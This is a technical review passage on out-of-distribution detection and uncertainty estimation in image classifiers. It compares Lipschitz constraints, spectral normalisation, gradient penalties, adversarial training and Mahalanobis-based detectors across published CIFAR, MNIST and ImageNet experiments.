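The features a network has learned for its task may give a better measure of distance than pixels do. In feature space, a brightened image of a dog may lie close to the original and far from an image of a cat. But an attacker changes pixels, so a guarantee about features protects against an attack only if the extractor's Lipschitz constant is known. That constant converts the guarantee into one about pixel distance, with all the faults of that measure. For example, if no feature change smaller than 0.5 can alter the prediction, and the extractor can stretch distances 58-fold, like the ten residual blocks in the previous section, the guaranteed pixel radius is 0.5/58, or about 0.009.

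Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, give up the guarantee about pixels. Their reason is that some inputs have no natural distance. "I am happy" and "I am sad" are equivalent if the task is to identify the sentence structure, and opposite if the task is to identify the mood. They therefore compare how much the loss differs between two inputs with how far apart the inputs are in one of the network's hidden layers:

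|loss at x − loss at x′| / distance between the features of x and x′.

A network is ε-knowledge continuous if the average of this ratio over pairs of inputs from the data distribution is below ε. Take a very small group of reference inputs, and consider the inputs whose features lie within δ of that group. The probability that the loss on such an input differs from the reference loss by more than η, on average, is at most

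ε · δ / η.

With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.5 and η = 1, at most 10% of these inputs have a loss that differs by more than 1.

This guarantee is weaker than a certified radius because it applies to changes in the features rather than the input. It also holds only with some probability over inputs from the data distribution, whereas a certified radius covers every perturbation within it. Sun and colleagues consider it an advantage that unusual inputs hardly affect their measure, because some of these inputs have no defined correct answer. But adversarial examples and OOD inputs are both unusual, so a network could behave badly on all of them and still satisfy the definition.

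### Comparing an input with its reconstruction

Measuring distance between features cannot undo feature collapse, but collapse is less harmful if the detector also uses the original input. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the image from the code. *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024) gives conditions under which an OOD image must produce either an unusual code or a poor reconstruction.

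They require the encoder to be co-Lipschitz, which limits how much it can shrink distances. Inputs whose codes lie within a ball of diameter t must themselves lie within a region of diameter at most Kt + k. The slack k lets the encoder lose small differences but not large ones. With K = 4 and k = 1, two images that are 10 apart must have codes at least (10 − 1)/4 = 2.25 apart. An OOD image at least 10 away from every familiar image therefore has an unusual code, at least 2.25 away from the code of any familiar image.

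If the encoder fails this condition, an upper limit on the decoder is enough. Suppose the encoder gives an OOD image almost the same code as a familiar image 10 away, with the two codes only 0.5 apart. If the decoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the two reconstructions differ by at most 0.5. If the familiar image's reconstruction is within 1 of the original, the OOD image must be at least

10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5

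away from its own reconstruction, so a detector can flag it by its reconstruction error. Without the upper limit, the decoder could turn two nearly identical codes into two very different images and reconstruct both well. In this design, then, an ordinary Lipschitz constraint does help detection. A constant decoder would satisfy the constraint but not the theorem, which also requires familiar images to have reconstruction errors below half the distance that separates them from OOD images.

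The result holds for any distance between images that obeys the triangle inequality, not only pixel distance. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that K, k and the decoder's constant are hard to determine for a trained network, so the theorem does not give a numerical guarantee for their own detector, which combines the reconstruction error with the size of the code. Trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, one version reached an AUROC of 0.99 on house numbers, but only 0.62 on CIFAR-100 and 0.53 on mirror images of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They attribute the poor result on mirror images to their small distance from the originals, which makes the theorem of little use.

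## Does constraining the network improve detection in experiments?

DUQ, SNGP and DDU each combine a constrained feature extractor with an output or detection score that depends on distance. If one of them outperforms an ordinary classifier, the improvement may come from either part. To separate the two, researchers train the same network with and without the constraint, changing nothing else. In these comparisons on images, the constraint clearly improved detection for a few pairs of training and OOD data but made little difference for most. Changing the output layer or the score usually had a larger effect.

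### DUQ with and without its penalty

To test whether DUQ's gradient penalty needs to be two-sided, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, compared it with a one-sided penalty,

λ · max(0, ‖∇f(x)‖² − 1),

where f is the sum of the input's similarities to all the class centroids. This penalty costs nothing when the gradient is shorter than 1, so it does not discourage flatness.

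This comparison of the one-sided and two-sided penalties uses only the two moons data, and its results are coloured maps, not AUROCs. Without a penalty, the network's certainty was high even far from the training data, and the one-sided penalty did not help. With the two-sided penalty, certainty was high only near the two crescents of training data. This fits the view that detection needs a limit on how much the network shrinks distances between inputs, as well as on how much it stretches them.

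However, even the two-sided penalty cannot rule out feature collapse, and van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation of its success "speculative". Two methods closer to the theory worked on the two moons dataset but not on larger image datasets. One penalised the gradients of the features themselves, and the other used a reversible feature extractor, which never gives two different inputs the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues concluded from the reversible extractor's failure that reducing the number of dimensions is an important part of why these models work, although it also makes a bi-Lipschitz extractor impossible.

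For their first image test, they trained a three-layer convolutional network on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The OOD images were MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Penalty strength λ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
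| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

The best penalty strength raised DUQ's AUROC on MNIST by 0.007, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs at that setting. Stronger penalties lowered the AUROC. The same network with an ordinary softmax layer reached only 0.843, so nearly all of DUQ's advantage came from its distance-based output.

The table also shows how hard it is to choose λ. Tuning it on MNIST would give DUQ an unfair advantage, so van Amersfoort and colleagues tuned it on NotMNIST instead. But λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5 score the same on NotMNIST, and on MNIST λ = 0.5 does worse than no penalty.

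The penalty helped much more when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers (SVHN). It raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, but lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and lengthened a training pass from 27 seconds to 103. The ordinary softmax network reached an AUROC of 0.906, so DUQ beat it only with the penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that, because images within a CIFAR-10 class vary so much, training pushes the network to collapse them onto the class centroid. If they are right, the penalty mostly counteracts a problem caused by DUQ's own output layer.

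Later results for DUQ were weaker. Mukhoti and colleagues trained it 25 times on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, and obtained 0.937 on house numbers, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary softmax network. They could not get DUQ to train on CIFAR-100.

Researchers disagree about the reason for that failure. Postels and colleagues attribute it to the class centroids, which become noisy when there are 100 classes with few images each. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) attributes it to the gradient penalty. In that paper's experiments, DUQ was carefully tuned and trained on CIFAR-100 with spectral normalisation instead of the penalty, and it reached an AUROC of 0.887 ± 0.063 on house numbers. DDU's results varied less, at 0.896 ± 0.016.

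### Spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process in SNGP

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP's two parts, spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process, separately and together. They also combined the Gaussian process with DUQ's gradient penalty. All the networks were Wide-ResNet-28-10s, and the detection score was softmax confidence. The table gives the average AUROC over ten training runs, with the training set before the arrow and the OOD set after it.

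| Network | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 → SVHN | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Gaussian process and gradient penalty | 0.939 | 0.900 | 0.777 | 0.789 |

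Spectral normalisation alone changed the AUROC by at most 0.002. This is weak evidence about the features, because softmax confidence does not measure distance from the training data. The AUROC might not have improved even if the constraint had preserved more distances.

The comparison between the Gaussian process alone and full SNGP is more informative, since the Gaussian process does use distances between features. Adding spectral normalisation to it changed the AUROC by −0.004, 0.000, +0.011 and +0.001. The largest gain is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.02 on each of the two figures. In the two moons example, by contrast, the Gaussian process had failed without spectral normalisation. (On a text benchmark, too, adding spectral normalisation helped more than in any of these image tests.)

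The gradient penalty did worse. It lowered the Gaussian process's AUROC in all four tests, and in three of them the AUROC fell below the ordinary network's. Liu and colleagues say that methods such as DUQ tend to constrain a network too much on complex tasks, which lowers its accuracy.

The SNGP paper interprets its results as evidence for distance awareness and highlights SNGP's 0.960 on house numbers, although the Gaussian process alone reached 0.964. The choice of detection score mattered more than spectral normalisation. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.984 for the same pair of datasets when the detection score is based on the size of the class scores.

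On ImageNet, the main results concern calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The average gap between the two over ten runs of a ResNet-50 was 0.032 for the ordinary network and 0.079 with spectral normalisation alone, so the constraint made calibration worse. The Gaussian process reduced the gap to 0.017 on its own and to 0.013 when combined with spectral normalisation.

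### Spectral normalisation in DDU

The constraint is more likely to show an effect in DDU, because DDU's score is the density of the features. Mukhoti and colleagues calculated this density for Wide-ResNet-28-10s with and without spectral normalisation. They compared it with the softmax entropy of the same networks, which is high when the predicted probabilities are spread over many classes. Each AUROC in the table is an average over 25 runs, except in the last row, which is for ensembles of five networks. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

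| Network and score | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 → Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 → SVHN | CIFAR-100 → Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Spectral normalisation, softmax entropy | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.826 |
| Ordinary, feature density | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| Spectral normalisation, feature density (DDU) | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
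| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | did not train | did not train |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| Ensemble, entropy of average prediction | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |

Spectral normalisation clearly improved detection by feature density in two of the five tests. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it raised the AUROC from 0.961 to 0.979, which cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.9% to 2.1%. On CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet, it took feature density from worse than softmax entropy to slightly better. In the other three tests, the gain in AUROC was 0.005 or less.

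The largest improvement in the table was on CIFAR-100 against house numbers, where spectral normalisation raised the AUROC of softmax entropy from 0.774 to 0.854. The AUROC of feature density stayed at 0.875. If the constraint worked by preserving distances, one would expect feature density to benefit more.

Liu and colleagues found no such improvement with the same architecture and the same two datasets. The AUROC of softmax confidence was 0.799 without spectral normalisation and 0.798 with it. One possible reason is that DDU also changes the residual network in two other ways. When an ordinary ResNet halves the resolution, its shortcut connection keeps only one position in each block of four, while DDU's averages all four. DDU also replaces the ReLU with a version that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Both changes preserve information that the network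 would otherwise lose. The ablation tables don't list them separately, so their contribution is unclear.

Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the experiment with VGG-16, an older architecture without residual connections. Spectral normalisation had little effect, as the theory predicts for such a network. It changed the AUROC of the network's feature density by at most 0.004 in either direction.

They conclude that residual connections probably matter more than spectral normalisation. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, feature density detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.893 in VGG-16 and 0.961 in the Wide-ResNet without spectral normalisation. But the two networks also differ in size, design and accuracy (93.6% against 96.0%), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of residual connections.

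The same problem affects their experiment with ambiguous digits. They trained three networks on a mixture of ordinary MNIST digits and generated ones that could be read in more than one way, then tested them on pictures of clothing. Feature density reached an AUROC of 0.714 with the small network LeNet, 0.890 with VGG-16 and 0.999 with a spectrally normalised ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 has both residual connections and the constraint, so either could explain its higher score.

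DDU's results on ImageNet were much weaker. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs selected because classifiers mistake them for familiar classes, it reached an AUROC of 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider version. Softmax entropy was near chance, at 0.507 and 0.504.

### Correct and incorrect predictions on corrupted images

Besides detecting unfamiliar inputs, an uncertainty score should show when a prediction is likely to be wrong. Postels and colleagues tested this by gradually corrupting images, for example with noise or blur. Here, AUROC is instead the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

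The experiments used ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested on 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. Other networks were trained to label every pixel in street scenes, using real photographs (Cityscapes) and images from the driving simulator CARLA. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
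| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalisation, yet SNGP outperformed softmax entropy on three of the four datasets, while DDU did worse on all four. (Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was consistently better than softmax entropy, but on CARLA it scored 0.001 lower.) The difference must therefore come mainly from how they compute uncertainty. SNGP derives it from the predictions, while DDU uses only the features. A method that is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs can be poor at predicting errors, because a blurred photograph of a dog may have unusual features even though the network still recognises the dog.

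MIR and DDU allow a closer comparison of constraints. Both fit Gaussian distributions to the features, but DDU uses spectral normalisation to discourage feature collapse, while MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input. MIR did much better than DDU on three datasets and about as well on Cityscapes.

### Does a stronger constraint help more?

If the constraint improves uncertainty estimates, strengthening it should help, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues varied its strength in small networks trained on MNIST, then tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They scored how well each method ranked its predictions from most to least reliable, with 0 for random and 1 for perfect, and correlated the scores with the setting that controls the constraint.

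The correlation was −0.83 for DUQ, so a stronger penalty went with worse rankings. It was 0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU. For these two methods, a smaller setting means a stronger constraint, and it is unclear whether Postels and colleagues reversed the sign to account for this. Either way, a stronger constraint went with better rankings for one method and worse rankings for the other. Only MIR, which does not constrain distances, showed a clear benefit from stronger regularisation, with a correlation of 0.76.

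They report that the strength of the distance-based constraints did not correlate strongly with OOD detection either. They suggest that this is because Euclidean distance between images means little. However, the MNIST experiment is a weak test of the bi-Lipschitz condition. The network's first layer reduced 784 pixel values to 100, so no setting could have made the network bi-Lipschitz.

### Residual connections without the constraint

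*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) tested residual connections more directly by comparing networks with no protection against feature collapse, with residual connections only, and with both residual connections and a Lipschitz constraint. It used two other single-pass methods: DUE, which puts a Gaussian process on the features, and NatPN, which estimates their density.

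In toy examples, combining residual connections with a Lipschitz constraint reduced feature collapse, but Charpentier and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the residual connections. On images, averaged over five runs, the combination could improve OOD detection for networks trained on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. It did not significantly improve detection for CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a collection of tissue images.

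The combination also made the networks less accurate on shifted versions of their training data. For example, a classifier trained on ordinary MNIST digits may later be given coloured ones. A detector should flag the change in colour, but the classifier should still label a coloured 3 as a 3. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that forcing the network to keep colour in its features gives it more chances to rely on irrelevant information.

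Other choices had larger effects. For DUE trained on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet instead of random ones raised the average detection result over five OOD datasets from 80.0 to 90.2 out of 100.

They also tested reconstruction, which MIR uses. It helped slightly on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100, and in toy examples some features still collapsed completely. MIR's good results on corrupted images therefore do not show that reconstruction solves feature collapse.

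### Why does the constraint often add so little?

The bound may be too loose to have much effect. Liu and colleagues used a bound of 6 on image networks, and Mukhoti and colleagues chose 3 for their experiment with ambiguous digits. If a layer's norm stays below the bound throughout training, the constraint has no effect on that layer. This could explain why spectral normalisation alone made almost no difference in Liu's CIFAR experiments.

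A loose bound cannot be the whole explanation, though, because spectral normalisation worsened calibration on ImageNet and so must have changed those networks. A tighter bound can reduce accuracy, and there is no good evidence that it would improve detection. Settling the question would require recording how often the rescaling takes effect and measuring how much the trained network shrinks distances between familiar and OOD images. AUROC alone is not enough to tell whether a constraint had no effect or preserved distances the detector did not need.

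The evidence that residual connections already provide most of the protection is stronger, because Charpentier and colleagues tested them separately. They observed this in trained networks, but it isn't guaranteed, because an unconstrained residual block can still collapse inputs. DUQ collapsed badly on CIFAR-10 despite using a ResNet-18, so residual connections may not be enough if the training loss pulls all the images in a class towards one point.

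The choice of output layer or score usually improves detection more than the constraint does. Excluding results for VGG-16, Van Amersfoort, Liu and Mukhoti and their colleagues tested a total of eleven pairs of training and OOD datasets. In eight of them, replacing a softmax score with their own output or score raised the AUROC more than then adding the constraint. For example, with CIFAR-100 as the training set and house numbers as the OOD images, the Gaussian process raised the AUROC by 0.036 and spectral normalisation by a further 0.011. Feature density raised it by 0.101, and adding the constraint gave no further gain.

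The three exceptions are DUQ on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and DDU on the two pairs where spectral normalisation clearly improved its density. In two of them, the distance-based score without the constraint was worse than the ordinary softmax score. A distance-based score depends on the network's features, so the constraint is most useful when those features would otherwise be poor. But none of the studies offers a reliable way to predict when this will happen. On house numbers, the constraint produced some of the clearest gains in some cases and no gain in others, depending on the training set and the method.

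Developers still include the constraints when they implement these methods. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses spectral normalisation for DDU and a gradient penalty for DUQ. A survey from July 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, considers single-pass methods attractive when a system has to respond quickly. Citing Postels and colleagues, it also warns that the reliability of these methods depends on the choice of architecture and training. It adds that the methods, including SNGP, cannot represent several distinct explanations of the same data, whereas an ensemble can when its members disagree.

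## Are adversarially robust networks better at detecting unfamiliar inputs?

Spectral normalisation often changed detection very little, perhaps because its bounds were too loose to change the networks. Adversarial training is a stronger test of whether low sensitivity helps detection, because it greatly reduces a network's sensitivity around its training images. In most comparisons, adversarially trained networks are no better at detection than ordinary networks, and often worse. The clearest improvements came from training that also used OOD images.

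### Adversarial training as a limit on sensitivity

Adversarial training trains a network on images perturbed to raise the loss. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020) prove in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that one version of this procedure is equivalent to penalizing how much the network stretches distances near its training images, even though adversarial training never computes a Lipschitz constant.

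The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of its flat-sided regions. If x and x + δ lie in the same region, then

f(x + δ) − f(x) = Jδ,

where J is the Jacobian at x. Over all perturbations of length at most ε, the largest possible length of Jδ is ε times the largest singular value of J. If the singular values are 3 and 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the worst perturbation moves the scores by 0.3. Training against that perturbation therefore pushes the largest singular value down. The attack finds the perturbation in the same way that power iteration finds a singular value: each step passes a vector forwards through the network and then back, which multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J.

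The equivalence is exact under these conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear, and all permitted perturbations of an image stay within one linear region.
- The attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed scores, not the usual cross-entropy loss.
- The attack's step size is infinite, so each step follows the current gradient and ignores the previous position.
- The sizes of the perturbation and of the change in scores are each measured by the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean length or the largest single value.

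If both sizes are measured with the Euclidean norm, the penalty applies to the largest singular value of J. Otherwise it applies to the corresponding operator norm, which is the size of the largest output J can produce from an input of size 1.

Ordinary adversarial training breaks some of these conditions, but Roth and colleagues report that the match remains close as long as J is nearly constant across the permitted perturbations. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training and an explicit penalty on J's largest singular value both greatly reduced J's singular values. A penalty on each layer's spectral norm barely changed them, although Roth and colleagues had set its strength to give the same clean accuracy.

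In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark and collection of robust networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) also found that ordinary networks were much more sensitive than robust networks with the same architecture. They measured sensitivity by searching near each of 256 images for the two points whose outputs differed most relative to the distance between them.

The penalty in Roth's theorem limits how much the network stretches differences between inputs, but not how much it shrinks them. In the example, the penalty would stay the same if the smaller singular value fell from 0.5 to zero, even though this would erase differences in that direction. The penalty also acts only near the training images, and unfamiliar inputs may not be near them.

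### Comparisons from 2020

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, compared detectors on two Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one ordinarily and one adversarially. The adversarial training allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that each detector missed when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, first for the ordinary network and then for the adversarially trained one.

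| Detector | MNIST | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet photos | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 28.2 → 77.9 | 17.8 → 65.3 | 24.7 → 72.8 | 30.3 → 70.9 | 13.3 → 99.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 18.5 → 71.9 | 23.4 → 68.7 | 31.1 → 68.6 | 24.6 → 57.6 | 0.0 → 93.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 8.9 → 9.4 | 10.8 → 63.5 | 7.3 → 46.0 | 76.5 → 73.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

ODIN rescales the class scores, changes the image slightly to raise the softmax confidence, and then uses that confidence to detect OOD images. Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about a collection of OOD images. The Mahalanobis detector measures distances between features. Across these three detectors and a fourth, each tested on six sets of images, adversarial training made detection worse in 19 of 24 cases, left it unchanged in four and improved it in one.

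Song and colleagues conclude that robust features are less useful for telling familiar and unfamiliar images apart. The two groups overlap much more in a t-SNE plot of the robust network's features, but the detection results are better evidence than the plot.

Croce and colleagues tested this finding on many more networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and used their softmax confidence to detect images from CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. Networks trained to resist max-norm perturbations, in which each colour value can change only by a limited amount, generally had lower AUROCs than ordinary networks. Those trained to resist Euclidean perturbations did about as well as ordinary ones. Extra training images could improve detection in ordinary networks but did not help max-norm-robust networks as much.

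The difference between the two types of perturbation may partly reflect their size. The benchmark's Euclidean limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Its max-norm limit is 8/255 per colour value, which allows a Euclidean distance of up to √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, so networks trained against max-norm perturbations have to resist some changes more than three times as large. This training also reduces accuracy more. All the highly max-norm-robust networks in the collection were noticeably less accurate than ordinary ones, while the best Euclidean-robust network was slightly more accurate than ordinary ones, at 95.7% against 94.8%.

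*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) found that detection worsened as Euclidean adversarial training became stronger. The table gives results for ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, with softmax confidence as the detection score. The average covers house numbers, CIFAR-100, classroom photographs, ImageNet pictures, smoothed noise and uniform noise, in which every colour value is random.

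| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Average AUROC | AUROC, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.950 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 0.927 | 0.946 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.889 | 0.832 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5, existing public network | 90.8% | 69.3% | 0.818 | 0.461 |

The last two networks have the same clean accuracy and nearly the same robust accuracy, but their average AUROCs differ by 0.071. Most of this difference comes from uniform noise, which the public network scored as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images slightly more than half the time. Augustin and colleagues attribute their network's better result to more aggressive data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a network detects OOD inputs.

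The results also suggest why detection became worse. Adversarial training at radius 0.5 reduced the average confidence on OOD images from 62.0% to 55.8%, which on its own should have helped. But the networks were well calibrated, so their average confidence on familiar images must have stayed close to their accuracy, which fell from about 96% to about 91%. The gap between the two averages therefore stayed at about 35 points, so the lower AUROC probably comes from the confidences spreading out and overlapping more.

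On larger images, even adversarial training with a small Euclidean radius harmed detection. Augustin and colleagues used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. They trained at a radius of 1.75, which is the same size per colour value as 0.25 on CIFAR-10. This reduced accuracy by about one point, from 96.6% to 95.5%, but lowered the average AUROC over five OOD sets from 0.929 to 0.858. On SVHN, by contrast, training at radius 0.25 left the average AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.970 compared with 0.969 without it.

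### A 2025 comparison across detection scores

*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with a robust one from RobustBench. Whether the robust network was better at detecting OOD inputs depended on the detection score. The table gives the average AUROC over six OOD sets.

| Detection score | Standard network | Robust network |
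|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.898 | 0.916 |
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.914 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 0.922 | 0.933 |
| ODIN | 0.863 | 0.788 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.879 | 0.749 |

The nearest-neighbour score improved with the robust network, so that network's features still contained useful differences between familiar and OOD images. The Mahalanobis distance also depends on distances between features, but it became much worse, probably because the Gaussian distributions behind it fitted these features poorly.

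Chen and colleagues describe the second network as adversarially robust, but they chose it for its accuracy on corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones. Roth's theorem covers only resistance to the worst small perturbation, which is a different property. The comparison also averages three training runs of the standard network but uses only one run of the robust network, and the two networks were trained by different methods. On ImageNet, two of the robust networks that Chen and colleagues tested had worse softmax-based detection than the standard one, especially for near OOD images.

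### RATIO trains on both kinds of input

Augustin and colleagues aimed for robustness and detection together. Their method, RATIO, applies adversarial training to both in-distribution and OOD images. It minimises

(average worst-case loss on training images) + λ · (average worst-case loss on OOD images),

where λ sets the weight of the OOD images. For a training image, the target is its correct class, and the search for the worst case covers perturbations of length up to 0.25 or 0.5. For an OOD image, the target is a probability of 1/K for each of the K classes, and the search covers lengths up to 1. The OOD images came from a collection of 80 million small photographs, and the tests used other collections.

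The table compares RATIO with two methods that use only part of this procedure. Outlier exposure trains on the same OOD images without perturbing anything. ACET, which Hein and colleagues tested with noise images, perturbs the OOD images but not the training images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Average AUROC | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.916 |
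| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.904 |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.916 |
| RATIO, radius 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 0.956 | 0.908 |

RATIO was highly robust and had a higher average AUROC than ordinary training. But outlier exposure had the highest average AUROC with no robustness, so RATIO's better detection came from the OOD training images, not from robustness.

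Training on OOD images did, however, improve robustness. ACET never perturbed a CIFAR-10 image in training, yet it classified 52.3% of them correctly under attack. At radius 0.25, RATIO's robust accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 65.0% for adversarial training alone. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on perturbed OOD images teaches the network to ignore irrelevant features, and that this carries over to ordinary images. They add that RATIO sees more images during training, which may reduce overfitting. (ACET used a smaller network, a ResNet-18, because training the ResNet-50 failed.)

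The average AUROC also hides differences between OOD sets. At radius 0.25, RATIO beat ordinary training on classroom photographs (0.983 versus 0.956) and uniform noise (0.999 versus 0.950), tied on CIFAR-100, and did slightly worse on house numbers and ImageNet pictures. When the training set was CIFAR-100, RATIO again had the higher average, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.732, compared with 0.811 for ordinary training. RATIO therefore improved detection of some far OOD images but not of near ones.

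### One score for OOD and adversarial inputs

Instead of making a network resist attacks, one can try to detect the attacked images and reject them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using the same kind of score for attacked images and OOD images. It needs no retraining. Like DDU, it fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features, but all the classes share one covariance matrix Σ. The score of an input x is

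M(x) = the largest value, over all classes c, of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

where h(x) is its feature vector and μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c. This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Suppose the features have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A departure of 1 from the class mean contributes 0.25 to the squared distance in the first coordinate and 100 in the second.

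Lee and colleagues added two steps to the basic Mahalanobis score. They changed each input slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs further. They also computed the score at several layers and took a weighted sum, with weights fitted on validation examples. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.899 for softmax confidence, 0.939 for the basic Mahalanobis score and 0.991 with both additions.

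With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the score detected 95.8% of CIFAR-10 images altered by one strong attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier detector. The detector flags these images, but the network still misclassifies them. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to evade it.

Detecting attacks this way depends partly on the sensitivity that robust training removes. If the feature extractor has a small Lipschitz constant, an attacked image's features stay close to those of the original, so the detector has only a small change to detect. An OOD image can still have features far from those of the training images, because it need not be close to any of them.

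Karunanayake and colleagues use the term "unified robustness" for a single method's ability to handle both OOD inputs and attacks on the classifier. They argue that one method is simpler to run and maintain than two, and that the two kinds of input may share useful patterns. But they note that earlier methods, including Lee's, needed different weights or thresholds for the two tasks. Lee and colleagues report that weights fitted on a simple attack also worked on more complex ones, and that they could fit the weights without real OOD images. Lee's results show that one type of score can serve both purposes, but not that the same trained detector can.

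Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish this from robust OOD detection, where the attacker targets the detector. *HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example to suggest that adversarial training for classification alone is not enough for robust OOD detection.

### High sensitivity as a warning sign

The network's sensitivity at a particular input can itself be a detection score. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, point out that a Lipschitz constant is one number for the whole network, so it does not reveal which images are most vulnerable. The gradient of the loss at an image does. For a small perturbation of length ε in the worst direction, the loss rises by about ε times the gradient's length. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is therefore roughly

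(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖,

where ℓ(x) is the current loss and ℓ₀ is the loss at which the image becomes misclassified. For cross-entropy with ten classes, ℓ₀ is at most ln 10, or about 2.3. If an image has a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of length 4, the estimated distance is at most 0.55. With a gradient of length 40, it is at most 0.055. Finlay and colleagues report that the length of the gradient can also help to detect images that someone has already attacked.

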